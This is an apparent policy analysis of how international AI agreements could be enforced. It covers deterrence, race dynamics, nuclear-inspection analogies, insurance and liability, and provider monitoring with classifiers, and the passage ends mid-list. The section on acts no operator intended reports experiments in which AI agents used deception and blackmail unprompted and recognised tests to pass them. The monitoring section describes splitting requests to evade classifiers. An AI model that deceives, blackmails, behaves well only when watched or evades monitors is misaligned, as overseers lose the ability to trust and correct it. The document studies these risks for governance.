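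A may also doubt that the victim would carry out its threat. When violations continue, the victim has a reason to punish the violator even if doing so hurts the victim too, because punishment can stop the next violation. After a one-time violation, sanctions or a counterattack would do the victim further harm without restoring what it lost. The victim might still want to warn other states or take revenge, but A could reasonably bet that it would make peace instead.

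Nuclear deterrence is the obvious counterexample, because governments take the threat of retaliation seriously even though retaliating after a nuclear war would restore nothing either. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that it doesn't always help a state to seem fully rational and in control. Retaliation also doesn't have to be certain to deter. Western governments stayed out when the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 because a Soviet military reaction was likely enough to make Hungary not worth the risk.

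Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate after losing everything else, and they can usually see where an attack comes from. The victim of an AI-run attack may have neither advantage. A government that would risk war within an hour of an unmistakable attack is less likely to do so seven months later, when it is only 80% sure who was responsible.

### Cheating to win a race

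A state might also break an agreement to get a decisive lead in AI itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival powers that have agreed to limit how they develop and deploy AI. Either can secretly break the limits. When the other finds out, it abandons the limits too, and both race.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which happens with probability r if they race. If the side that cheats first wins with probability w, cheating doesn't pay as long as

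W × (1 − r) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider W = 1.5 and r = 0.1 reasonable. With those values, neither side cheats unless it expects to win at least 74% of the time. If each side would discover cheating almost immediately, the cheater's chance of winning (w) is close to 50%, so the agreement is stable. The longer a violation stays hidden, the bigger the cheater's lead and the more likely the response will come too late to matter.

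The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If W is 2, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Also, in the model, defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, which can make cheating more tempting than it is in the model.

In this model, a more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about a race that has already started. Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser gets nothing, and whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 100. If A expects its rival to deploy anyway, waiting is worth −20 to A, and deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 20 = −12. If the disaster would cost each side 1,000, waiting is worth −200 and deploying first is worth −192.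 Deploying first is better by 8 in both cases, because A faces the same risk of disaster whichever side deploys first.

The two results differ because Aarne and Petrie compare cheating with an agreement that the other side keeps, while the race has no such agreement to lose. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore deter a member only while that member trusts the others to comply. One remedy in *Strategic Preemption* is for the winner to give the loser half the prize. A would then gain nothing by deploying first, but it would have to trust the winner to keep a promise that nobody could enforce.

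### The one violator who remains

Imperfect deterrence can be good enough when each violation does limited harm. Suppose 100 groups want to break a rule, and fear of punishment stops 99 of them. If the rule forbids data theft and each theft would cost $10 million, the total loss falls from $1 billion to $10 million. Most governments would call that a success. But if the rule forbids releasing an engineered pathogen and one release would kill ten million people, the one group that isn't deterred would still kill that many.

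If a threat stops each of 100 groups with 99% probability, and the groups decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%. To get this below 1%, the threat would have to stop each group with a probability of about 99.99%. Nothing in the research on punishment suggests that threats are that reliable.

This *residual harm* determines how much prevention is worth. A check that stopped half of the remaining attempts would prevent an average of $5 million in thefts or five million deaths. It could easily be too expensive or too invasive of privacy to justify for preventing the thefts, but still be well worth having to prevent the deaths.

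### "After detection—what?"

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In January 1961, the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret tests. That month, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", that the risk of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

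A RAND study by Iklé (1960), *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already divided the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: the response of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. Iklé also thought that sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more.

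Restoring the military balance has a different weakness, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. If a state tests weapons in secret and the others respond by resuming their own tests, the violator is no worse off than if there had been no agreement. If they never find out, it is ahead. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured countries would have to go beyond restoring the balance, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the other side only restores the balance, by going back to racing. This deters cheating only because both sides prefer the agreement to a race.

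By 2001 governments had many more ways to respond to violations than in 1961, including inspection bodies and better-targeted sanctions. Yet Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a regime change. Syria has since followed the same pattern, opening its chemical weapons sites only after Assad fell.

One of the four cases in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, by the American security think tank NIPP, is more encouraging. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could tolerate the six-year delay because the radar was unfinished and gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage.

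Roberts also noticed that states rarely try to punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. An AI-run attack could be decisive for one country and hardly affect the rest, so the victim might find few allies. For some violations, restoring the balance isn't an option. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response to Russia's cheating.

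### Discovery before the weapon exists

Nuclear inspectors avoid part of this problem by trying to discover that material is missing before a state can turn it into a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from power plants and laboratories to bombs, and its agreements call for this kind of *timely detection*.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. It defines *conversion time* as the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it already had the factories and had tested everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these times with the agency's standard goals for detection.

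| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, a state could finish the weapon parts before inspectors were due to notice anything missing. Cochran considers the conversion times realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even detection within those times would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before governments could begin to put pressure on the state.

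For a prohibited use of AI, the equivalent of conversion time would be the time between the first step an outsider could notice and irreversible harm. This may be only hours for a data theft. It could be months for a grid attack, if the agent breaks in and waits, or for a pathogen that someone still has to make in a laboratory. An agreement could rely on a slower investigation where this interval is long, provided someone is watching for the first step.

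Plutonium is easier to track than AI because a state has to remove it from somewhere, and inspectors can measure what is left. A state can copy a model without using anything up. It can also switch a model from testing its own power grid to attacking another country's just by giving it new instructions, so for many uses the conversion time is close to zero.

This partly explains why people who borrow from nuclear inspection usually apply it to the development of AI rather than its use. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for equivalents of 24 IAEA tools in model development and computing hardware. For example, a list of all the hardware in a data centre could correspond to a nuclear plant's inventory of material. Harack and colleagues also emphasise controls on which models states can create, but concede that such controls are too blunt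 for some purposes. These controls can't separate defensive from offensive hacking, because the difference depends on who is using the model and why.

Even for development, a deadline that works today may soon be too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading state that pauses its AI development under an agreement while a rival might cheat. The leader stays ahead if it restarts before the rival catches up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If members took nine months to detect cheating and respond, they would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. The agreement would have to shorten the permitted response time over time, schedule an earlier end to the pause, or add other safeguards.

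### Responses decided in advance

Members could make a threat more believable by leaving themselves less to decide after a violation. One way is *posted collateral*, like the deposit with an outside custodian discussed earlier. The custodian can hand over the assets even if the victim is too weak or too frightened to punish the violator. But the collateral still has to be worth more than what the violator gains. If A has a 60% chance of losing it immediately, it must be worth more than 167 to deter an attack worth 100 to A.

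Governments may accept very large losses. Russia had roughly $300 billion in central bank reserves in Western countries when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and those countries froze the money within days. This is an imperfect test, because Russia had not posted the money as collateral and its leaders may not have expected to lose it, but it does show that having a large sum within an opponent's reach doesn't guarantee restraint.

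Computing hardware might be better collateral than money. Harack and colleagues note that a country leaving an agreement might be able to seize any equipment on its own territory, so A's collateral would have to be abroad. If A kept its most powerful data centres in a neutral country and broke the rules, it could lose both a valuable asset and the means to continue. A government might accept this for civilian AI, but it seems very unlikely to keep its military systems where a foreign government could switch them off.

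*Automatic retaliation* addresses the suspicion that the victim will back down. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make a nuclear response possible even if an attack killed its leaders. The danger is that a false alarm could trigger retaliation. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled a launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false, but an automatic response could have started a war.

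Evidence about AI-run attacks is usually weaker than satellite evidence of a missile launch. If it identifies the right state 80% of the time, automatic retaliation will hit an innocent state in one case out of five. Members could limit the damage by automating only steps they can reverse, such as suspending chip sales to the suspect during an investigation. But a temporary suspension probably won't deter a government that expects to win a war or a race for AI dominance.

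Members could also rely on denial rather than punishment, by building chips that block forbidden computations or stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that secretly found a way around these controls would gain a larger lead, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. But if members only check each other's computers without restricting them, one violation could lead everyone to switch to forbidden uses at once.

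A third response is to destroy the project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its efforts. Rivals could start with covert interference in the training of its models and go as far as bombing data centres. The proposal, named "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after mutual assured destruction, would avoid the main weakness of punishing a one-shot violation, since rivals would act while they were still strong enough to do so. Attribution would also be easier, because a large data centre has a known location and usually a known owner.

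Sabotage, however, requires rivals to know how close a project is to success, and a state that fears sabotage will hide the project or spread it over many sites. Rivals may also act on a false alarm. Harack and colleagues quote Schelling's warning that a state about to acquire an overwhelming surprise weapon could provoke "a desperate last-minute attempt" to strike it first. The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges for over a year, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Sabotage also offers little protection against a prohibited use that needs no special project. If A can attack a power grid with a model it already runs for ordinary work, its rivals have no obvious target until the attack begins.

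### Violations too small to punish

Enforcement can also fail because each violation is too small to be worth punishing. The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity of material at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes the same amount in many small steps. Cochran gives the example of a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That fuel contains about 800 kg of plutonium, and the plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5% to 1%, or 4 to 8 kg. A state could therefore divert about enough for a bomb in a year without the loss standing out from ordinary errors. At a commercial plant ten times as large, it could do so in about a month.

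With AI, others may notice each violation and still do nothing. Suppose A's agents regularly copy a few files from foreign ministries. Each theft does the victims 1 unit of harm, and imposing sanctions would do them 5. They have no reason to respond to any single theft, so A can steal files 20 times and do 20 units of harm. Anyone who protested over the latest theft would seem to be overreacting.

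Nuclear inspectors deal with small diversions by adding up what entered and left a plant over a period. Members of an AI agreement could similarly review each other's conduct once a year and base the penalty on the total. A could then no longer avoid punishment by keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing. The repeated-game condition would also apply again, because A would be weighing a continuing gain against a continuing loss.

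Combining evidence from several incidents can also make attribution easier. Suppose investigators are only 60% sure that A was behind each of ten thefts. If these judgements are independent, the chance that A committed none of them is about one in 10,000. The victims could then be confident that A had broken the agreement without being sure about any particular theft. But if all ten judgements rely on the same clue, such as a shared server, they may all be wrong for the same reason, so ten thefts would be little more evidence against A than one.

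Members can also repair an agreement more easily after small violations. In Aarne and Petrie's model, cooperation can recover if the cheater hasn't gained too large an advantage. They suggest that the cheater could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while, although finding one secret data centre would make the other members suspect there were more.

The most dangerous small violations are those that add up to a one-shot violation. If A's agents break into one foreign substation, the victim can remove them and complain, but if they quietly get into 100 over several years, A may be able to black out the whole country in one night. An annual review of the damage would find almost none before then, so the review would also have to count the substations A could already switch off.

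## Which actors cannot be deterred by punishment?

When a single violation can do decisive harm, the few actors whom no threat would stop matter more than all the others. Threats can fail to stop them for five reasons:

- *They can't pay.* The oil company Remnant began operating in the Permian Basin in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy protection within four years. It left 401 wells scattered across New Mexico, as ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports.
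- *The law can't reach them.* After the hijacking of the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, Italy let the leader of the group responsible go. The United States was unwilling to pay the diplomatic cost of preventing it.
- *They have little left to lose.* On one day in 1983, two prisoners at the federal penitentiary in Marion, Illinois, each killed a guard. Both were already serving life sentences, and no death penalty applied.
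- *They accept or seek death.* The hijackers of 11 September 2001 are the best-known example.
- *They don't expect to be caught.* In June 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police suspected a local resident.

Raising the official penalty would help little in any of these cases. Better attribution would mainly affect people who don't expect to be caught, since the others might act even if everyone knew who they were.

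The reason punishment fails to deter an actor can also change. By March 1995 the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo expected a police raid. Punishment had become a real prospect, but they no longer saw much to gain by holding back, and they released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

### Harm that exceeds the violator's assets

Someone who can't pay a penalty as large as the harm they cause is *judgment-proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this distorts decisions. A company with assets of 10 that might cause harm of 1,000 can lose only 10, so it treats the harm as if it were a hundred times smaller.

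Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of such a disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The expected harm falls from 2 to 1, so the safeguard is worth up to 1 to society. The company's own expected loss falls only from 0.02 to 0.01, so it will pay at most 0.01. If courts hold it liable only for carelessness, installing the safeguard frees it from all liability, so it will pay up to 0.02, which is still far less than the safeguard is worth to society.

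The company also has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without the safeguard, a fair premium would be 2, and 99% of that would cover harm the company would never have to pay for. But if the law requires full insurance and the insurer can check for the safeguard, installing it cuts the premium from 2 to 1, so the safeguard is worth as much to the company as to society. If the insurer can't check, compulsory insurance may make things worse, because the company no longer risks even its own 10.

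Another remedy is to let only companies with enough assets take part. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can exclude parties whose activities would be worthwhile. However, Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that banning judgment-proof parties (those who can't pay for the harm they cause) altogether could be best when care reduces the size of the harm rather than its probability. Limiting how many AI agents one customer can run is an example of care that reduces the size of the harm.

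The best evidence on insurance requirements comes from Texas, which in 2001 made oil and gas drillers insure against environmental damage they couldn't afford to pay for. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared small and large drillers before and after the change. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This is consistent with small drillers having counted on bankruptcy. Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry.

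Texas collects bonds from drillers to pay for plugging their wells, but this requirement did not solve the problem. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandoned wells in the state after 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in a single year. A bond protects the public only up to its value. Companies can also move assets out of reach, and ProPublica reports that Remnant's leaders shuffled assets and liabilities between companies they managed.

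### Insurance for AI developers

Insurance is harder to apply to AI than to oil drilling, which has a long record of accidents from which insurers can calculate premiums. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that one company can insure against. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion and growing fast, was a borderline case.

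A large enough disaster would leave any developer unable to pay the damages it owed. If an engineered pandemic cost $10 trillion, insurance of $20 billion would cover 0.2% of it. Trout put the market values of Alphabet and Microsoft in the low trillions, so even the entire value of either company would not cover the rest. Existing insurance policies would probably pay nothing for state A's attack on the power grid, because they almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

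Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to buy catastrophe-only insurance from one specialised insurer, which they would ideally own together. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. The specialised insurer could inspect its members and fund safety research, which individual companies neglect because their competitors would share the benefits. Trout also expects this insurer to counteract overconfidence among young companies competing for customers.

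There are serious objections to compulsory insurance and asset requirements. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base a premium on. Trout reviews work by sceptics who have documented insurers underpricing risks to win business, or encouraging clients to comply superficially and hide information. Legislators might also feel less need for direct regulation once insurance was compulsory. A strict asset requirement would leave AI development to a few very rich companies.

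Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use nuclear power as a model for AI liability. US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum available insurance, which speeds up compensation but leaves losses above the cap uncovered. A nuclear operator is also liable for harm that others cause if its security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse of their systems.

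All of these measures make developers more careful, but they have no direct effect on people who misuse the models, because someone planning an attack such as a city blackout won't buy insurance for it.

### Can anyone deter terrorists?

Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, reject three reasons many analysts have given for thinking terrorists cannot be deterred: that they are irrational, that they care more about their cause than their lives, and that they have no "return address" for retaliation. Even if some individuals are irrational, groups usually choose tactics that serve their goals. Suicide attacks rose from 41 in the 1980s to 174 between 2000 and 2003. Following the political scientist Robert Pape, Trager and Zagorcheva attribute this rise to the attacks' success in winning concessions from democracies.

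A large attack also needs people who don't intend to die in it, such as financiers and suppliers, some of whom value their money and freedom. Preparations for the 11 September attacks took about five years. A person willing to die for certain success may not be willing to join a long plan that will probably fail. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore recommend punishing early steps, when the gain is still distant and uncertain and even a moderate penalty may outweigh it.

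Their most important argument is that a state can deter even the groups most committed to their cause, which may not fear death but do fear losing what they fight for. Most groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations were mainly concerned with local conflicts in which US involvement could change the outcome. The United States could offer to stay out as long as they didn't help anyone attack Americans. In the southern Philippines, the American and Philippine governments accommodated some of the aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front. They could withdraw these concessions if the group cooperated with al-Qaeda or its regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah.

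The state's offer is as important as its threat, because a group that expects its enemies to destroy it whatever it does has no reason for restraint. A concession also has to be something the state can take back. Releasing prisoners can't be taken back, so it gives the state no hold over the group.

Partial deterrence may also be possible. In 1996 Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians, although fighting in southern Lebanon continued. The arrangement largely held until the 2006 war.

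These cases show that bargains with violent groups are possible, but not how often they work. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter a highly motivated group whose aims are directly opposed to the state's. They thought only parts of al-Qaeda fitted this description for the United States. They also warn that such a group may stop its smaller attacks while it prepares a larger one. A quiet period would therefore be weak evidence that the threat of punishment was working in an agreement that has to prevent one-shot violations.

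### How often investigators identified terrorists

Terrorists are also easier to identify than the "return address" argument suggests. In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press (2013) used a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008 to study whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous (The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013)).

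| Attacks | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths, worldwide | 40% |
| 100 deaths or more, worldwide | 73% |
| 10 deaths or more, in the US or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The pattern fits Lindsay's argument that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise. However, many terrorist groups want credit for an attack, which probably makes them easier to identify than a state that wants to stay hidden. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press trace the success in identifying attackers to intercepted phone calls, computer surveillance, informants and tips from allies. Little of it came from laboratory forensics.

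Lieber and Press argue that the state behind a nuclear attack would also be easy to find, but they base this on a short list of suspects rather than a measured success rate. Few established groups have state sponsors, and those that do typically have only one. Of the states that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A government would also give a bomb only to a group it knew well, and investigators would look at that relationship first.

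In *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the conclusion about deliberate transfers but considers theft of nuclear material a more realistic danger. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that the supplier could be an individual, like the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) cautioned that attribution might not deter states from supplying material for an anonymous attack.

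The short list of suspects is the part of the nuclear attribution argument that applies least to AI. A terrorist group needs a state's weapon or material to get a nuclear bomb, but it can download an open-weight model without anyone's help.

### Punishing those who help

If the culprit is undeterrable, an agreement can threaten someone whose help the culprit needs. The law does this when it makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. According to Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, such liability works best if the party that pays has much larger assets than the one that did the harm, and can observe and control its behaviour. Parties that might contribute to an AI-run attack meet these conditions to different degrees:

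| Party | What it could lose | What it can see or control |
|---|---|---|
| State sponsor | Trade, security, perhaps its government | Whom it helps, but not everything they do |
| Host state | Trade and aid | People on its territory, if its police can find them |
| Provider | Often large assets | Requests to its models, and access to them |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Varies | Almost nothing after release |
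| Compute supplier | Often large assets | Who rents how much, but usually not for what |

Providers are the most promising target for liability because they can watch what customers do and close their accounts. Liability could make compute suppliers check who their customers are, but the suppliers often couldn't tell an attack from ordinary work. If a company publishes its model, liability could influence only its decision to publish and the precautions it takes beforehand.

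Similarly, when an offshore oil operator goes bankrupt, regulators may make earlier owners pay to close down the wells, which Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle* calls "boomerang liability". This gives companies a reason to sell only to buyers that can afford the clean-up.

Before members punish a helper, investigators have to establish how it contributed and how much it was to blame, but they may not need to identify the culprit. If they can show that an attack ran on a provider's model and that the provider had ignored obvious warnings, members could fine the provider even if the account holder remained unknown. Levi, in a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes a state that deliberately gives terrorists a weapon from one whose poor security lets them take it. Treating both as guilty might make governments guard their weapons better, but it would punish some for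 a theft they had tried to prevent.

Attackers could also exploit such a rule. A state could run its agents through a provider in a rival country, so that the provider would be penalized for the attack.

The burden may fall on people who did nothing wrong. In 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon partly to make the Lebanese government restrain Hezbollah. About 400,000 people fled north, and the bombardment killed many civilians, including 102 sheltering in a United Nations compound. Sanctions on a host state are less brutal but can still hurt a population that has no influence over the hackers. Poor countries with weak police forces would be especially at risk. Providers that fear fines might refuse service to whole countries, or to security researchers whose legitimate work looks like hacking.

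Members could reduce the unfairness by penalising only specific failures, such as not checking a large customer's identity or not closing an account after a warning. This would also deter better, because a provider that pays the same fine whether or not it takes precautions gains little by taking them, unless they make an attack less likely. Suppose a check costs 1 and reduces the chance of a fine of 20 from 10% to 8%. The check saves the provider only 0.4 on average, which is less than it costs. If providers that make the check are exempt from the fine, it saves 2 on average and is worth paying for.

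### More people capable of serious harm

Most actors capable of great harm used to be states and large organisations, with territory, property or a reputation to lose. AI has begun to give small groups some of the same capabilities. Suppose that 20 states and 2,000 small groups want to carry out a certain attack, and that one in 20 of each would not be deterred by punishment. If AI makes the attack possible for the small groups as well as the states, the number of undeterrable actors able to carry it out rises from one to 101.

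AI may also leave fewer people to threaten. Trager and Zagorcheva's strategy works partly because a terrorist plot needs financiers, recruiters and technicians, some of whom can be frightened off. If AI agents do the technicians' work, the plot needs fewer people. Investigators would then have fewer phone calls to intercept and fewer accomplices who might inform, and the high success rates that Lieber and Press found relied on intercepted calls and informants. Preparations could also take weeks instead of years, leaving less time to detect and punish the early steps.

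Some small groups can be deterred. Extortionists usually want to stay free to spend the money, and many hackers have careers to lose. Governments can't pursue 2,000 groups at once, but Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state could announce it will concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, which gives each group a reason to avoid being the most dangerous. This might restrain criminal gangs that watch each other closely, but it would do little to deter a lone operator planning a single attack.

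Someone who doesn't fear punishment may still need an account with an AI provider that does, and the provider can ban them. This helps only as long as the models capable of the worst harm run on providers' computers. Once comparable open-weight models are available, a ban only inconveniences the person by making them switch models.

### Acts no operator intended

An AI agent may also break a rule that its operator wanted it to obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* cites Anthropic experiments in which agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. If A tells an agent to test A's own power grid and the agent breaks into a neighbour's, A's leaders never ordered the intrusion, so no threat could have deterred them from ordering it. The threat of a penalty could still lead them to choose and supervise their agents more carefully, just as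 liability for accidents encourages people to take precautions.

If the penalty for accidents is much lower, however, a deliberate attacker will claim to have had one. In the grid example, a penalty of 30 after one year amounted to an expected punishment of 14.7, enough to deter an attack worth 10. Suppose the penalty for an accident is 10 and other members believe A's excuse half the time. The expected punishment for a deliberate attack falls to 9.8, and A attacks. If the accident penalty were 15, the expected punishment would be 11, and A would not attack.

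A reader raised a similar objection to Lieber and Press about nuclear weapons, suggesting that a government could blame a rogue part of its security forces. The reader noted that the United States had done little to punish Pakistan as a whole after finding Osama bin Laden there. Press replied that no sane leader would stake the country's survival on an enemy accepting this excuse after a nuclear attack. That is persuasive for a nuclear attack, but a government's claim that its AI agents acted without orders is much more believable because AI agents sometimes do, and the victim of a smaller attack may be glad to accept it.

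Members could reserve the lower penalty for a state that reports the intrusion itself, stops the agent and helps the victim remove it, all within hours. An honest operator loses little by doing this, while a deliberate attacker would have to give up most of what it wanted from the attack.

Another approach is to penalise the AI agent itself. Under the law-following AI proposal, an agent could have legal duties without having a person's rights, much as a ship can be the defendant in an admiralty case. A court could compensate victims from a fund set aside for the agent, or a regulator could stop the agent by revoking its licence to use computing power. Neither penalty would deter the agent unless the prospect of it affected the agent's choices. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested giving agents something to lose by having human intermediaries promise them rewards for good performance.

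*The Law-Following AI Framework* questions whether an agent would reliably behave well under such rules. In some experiments, models recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour to pass. An agent like this might obey the law only when it expected someone to be watching.

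## What can live monitoring catch, and can stored records replace it?

A provider that notices an attack in time can cut off even an attacker who doesn't fear punishment. The large AI companies already monitor their own services for this purpose.

### Checks on every request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the company checks every request to its Claude Fable models with *classifiers*, smaller AI programs that learn to recognise particular kinds of content. The classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and web pages, and can stop an answer partway through. The service usually passes requests for help building malware to a less capable model, and it refuses some other requests outright.

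Examining every exchange closely would take a lot of computing power, so Anthropic developed a two-stage system, described in its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A lightweight classifier screens all exchanges and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads only to a second check. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the full system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs one-fortieth of the computing power of an earlier classifier.

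At these rates, the first stage would flag about 55,000 exchanges in a million, and the system would refuse about 500. Suppose ten of the million came from an attacker and the system caught all ten. About 490 of the 500 refusals, or 98%, would then affect innocent users. Losing one answer usually does them little harm, but nobody should be sanctioned because of a single refusal. Live monitoring can therefore act on evidence that is much too weak to support an accusation.

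False alarms are far more common when a company draws the boundary cautiously. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Even after the update, Fable remained unusable for professional drug development. Anthropic also warns people doing routine security work to expect frequent diversions.

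Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, or divide an intrusion into steps that each look like ordinary network maintenance. Providers therefore also use software and human reviewers to check activity across whole accounts, and they close accounts that break the rules. Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025. For the second half, *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately* cites company figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed, but many users with a good case may not have appealed.

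None of these figures measures how much misuse the providers miss. Account reviews are also slower than classifiers. The attackers who used stolen access keys for weeks had done much of their damage before Anthropic banned them.

### The privacy cost

A provider's software needs access to old requests to find patterns across many of them. Many businesses had agreements for *zero data retention*, under which the provider deletes each exchange after processing it. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, even for these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that only a small group of approved reviewers can read the stored exchanges, for example after an automated system flags something, and that a tamper-proof log records every time they do.

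Banks, hospitals and law firms have confidentiality duties that make such a policy hard to accept. After customers objected, Anthropic began to back away from it in September (Willing 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under the planned replacement, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to see the content (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

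OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, except that OpenAI also receives each alert. OpenAI learns only the suspected type of misuse and its severity. It can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can choose to share the underlying records.

Both designs suit a bank worried about a thief using its access keys. They are less suited to enforcing an agreement between states, because the customer may be the violator. If state A's security service were the customer, Anthropic's classifiers could still block individual requests, but alerts about a wider pattern would go to A's own staff. OpenAI could close A's account, but other governments would have no evidence unless A released it.

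### Models that no provider watches

Classifiers are separate programs that run alongside a model, so people who run an open-weight model themselves and states that host their own models can leave them out.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring *inference*, which means running a trained model to get answers, requires inspectors to know about every copy of the model. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one closely watched data centre. This could work only if the developer has not already published the parameters.

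Live monitoring therefore works best on the customers of AI companies, many of whom courts can also reach. An agreement on power grids most needs to restrain foreign militaries, where live monitoring works worst. A would be very reluctant to let outside inspectors watch its military's AI systems at work.

### Recording now and checking later

A could instead record what its models do and let inspectors check the records later. Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments in such an arrangement:

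1. A applies the rule to its own AI systems.
2. A gives the inspectors a commitment about what those systems did.
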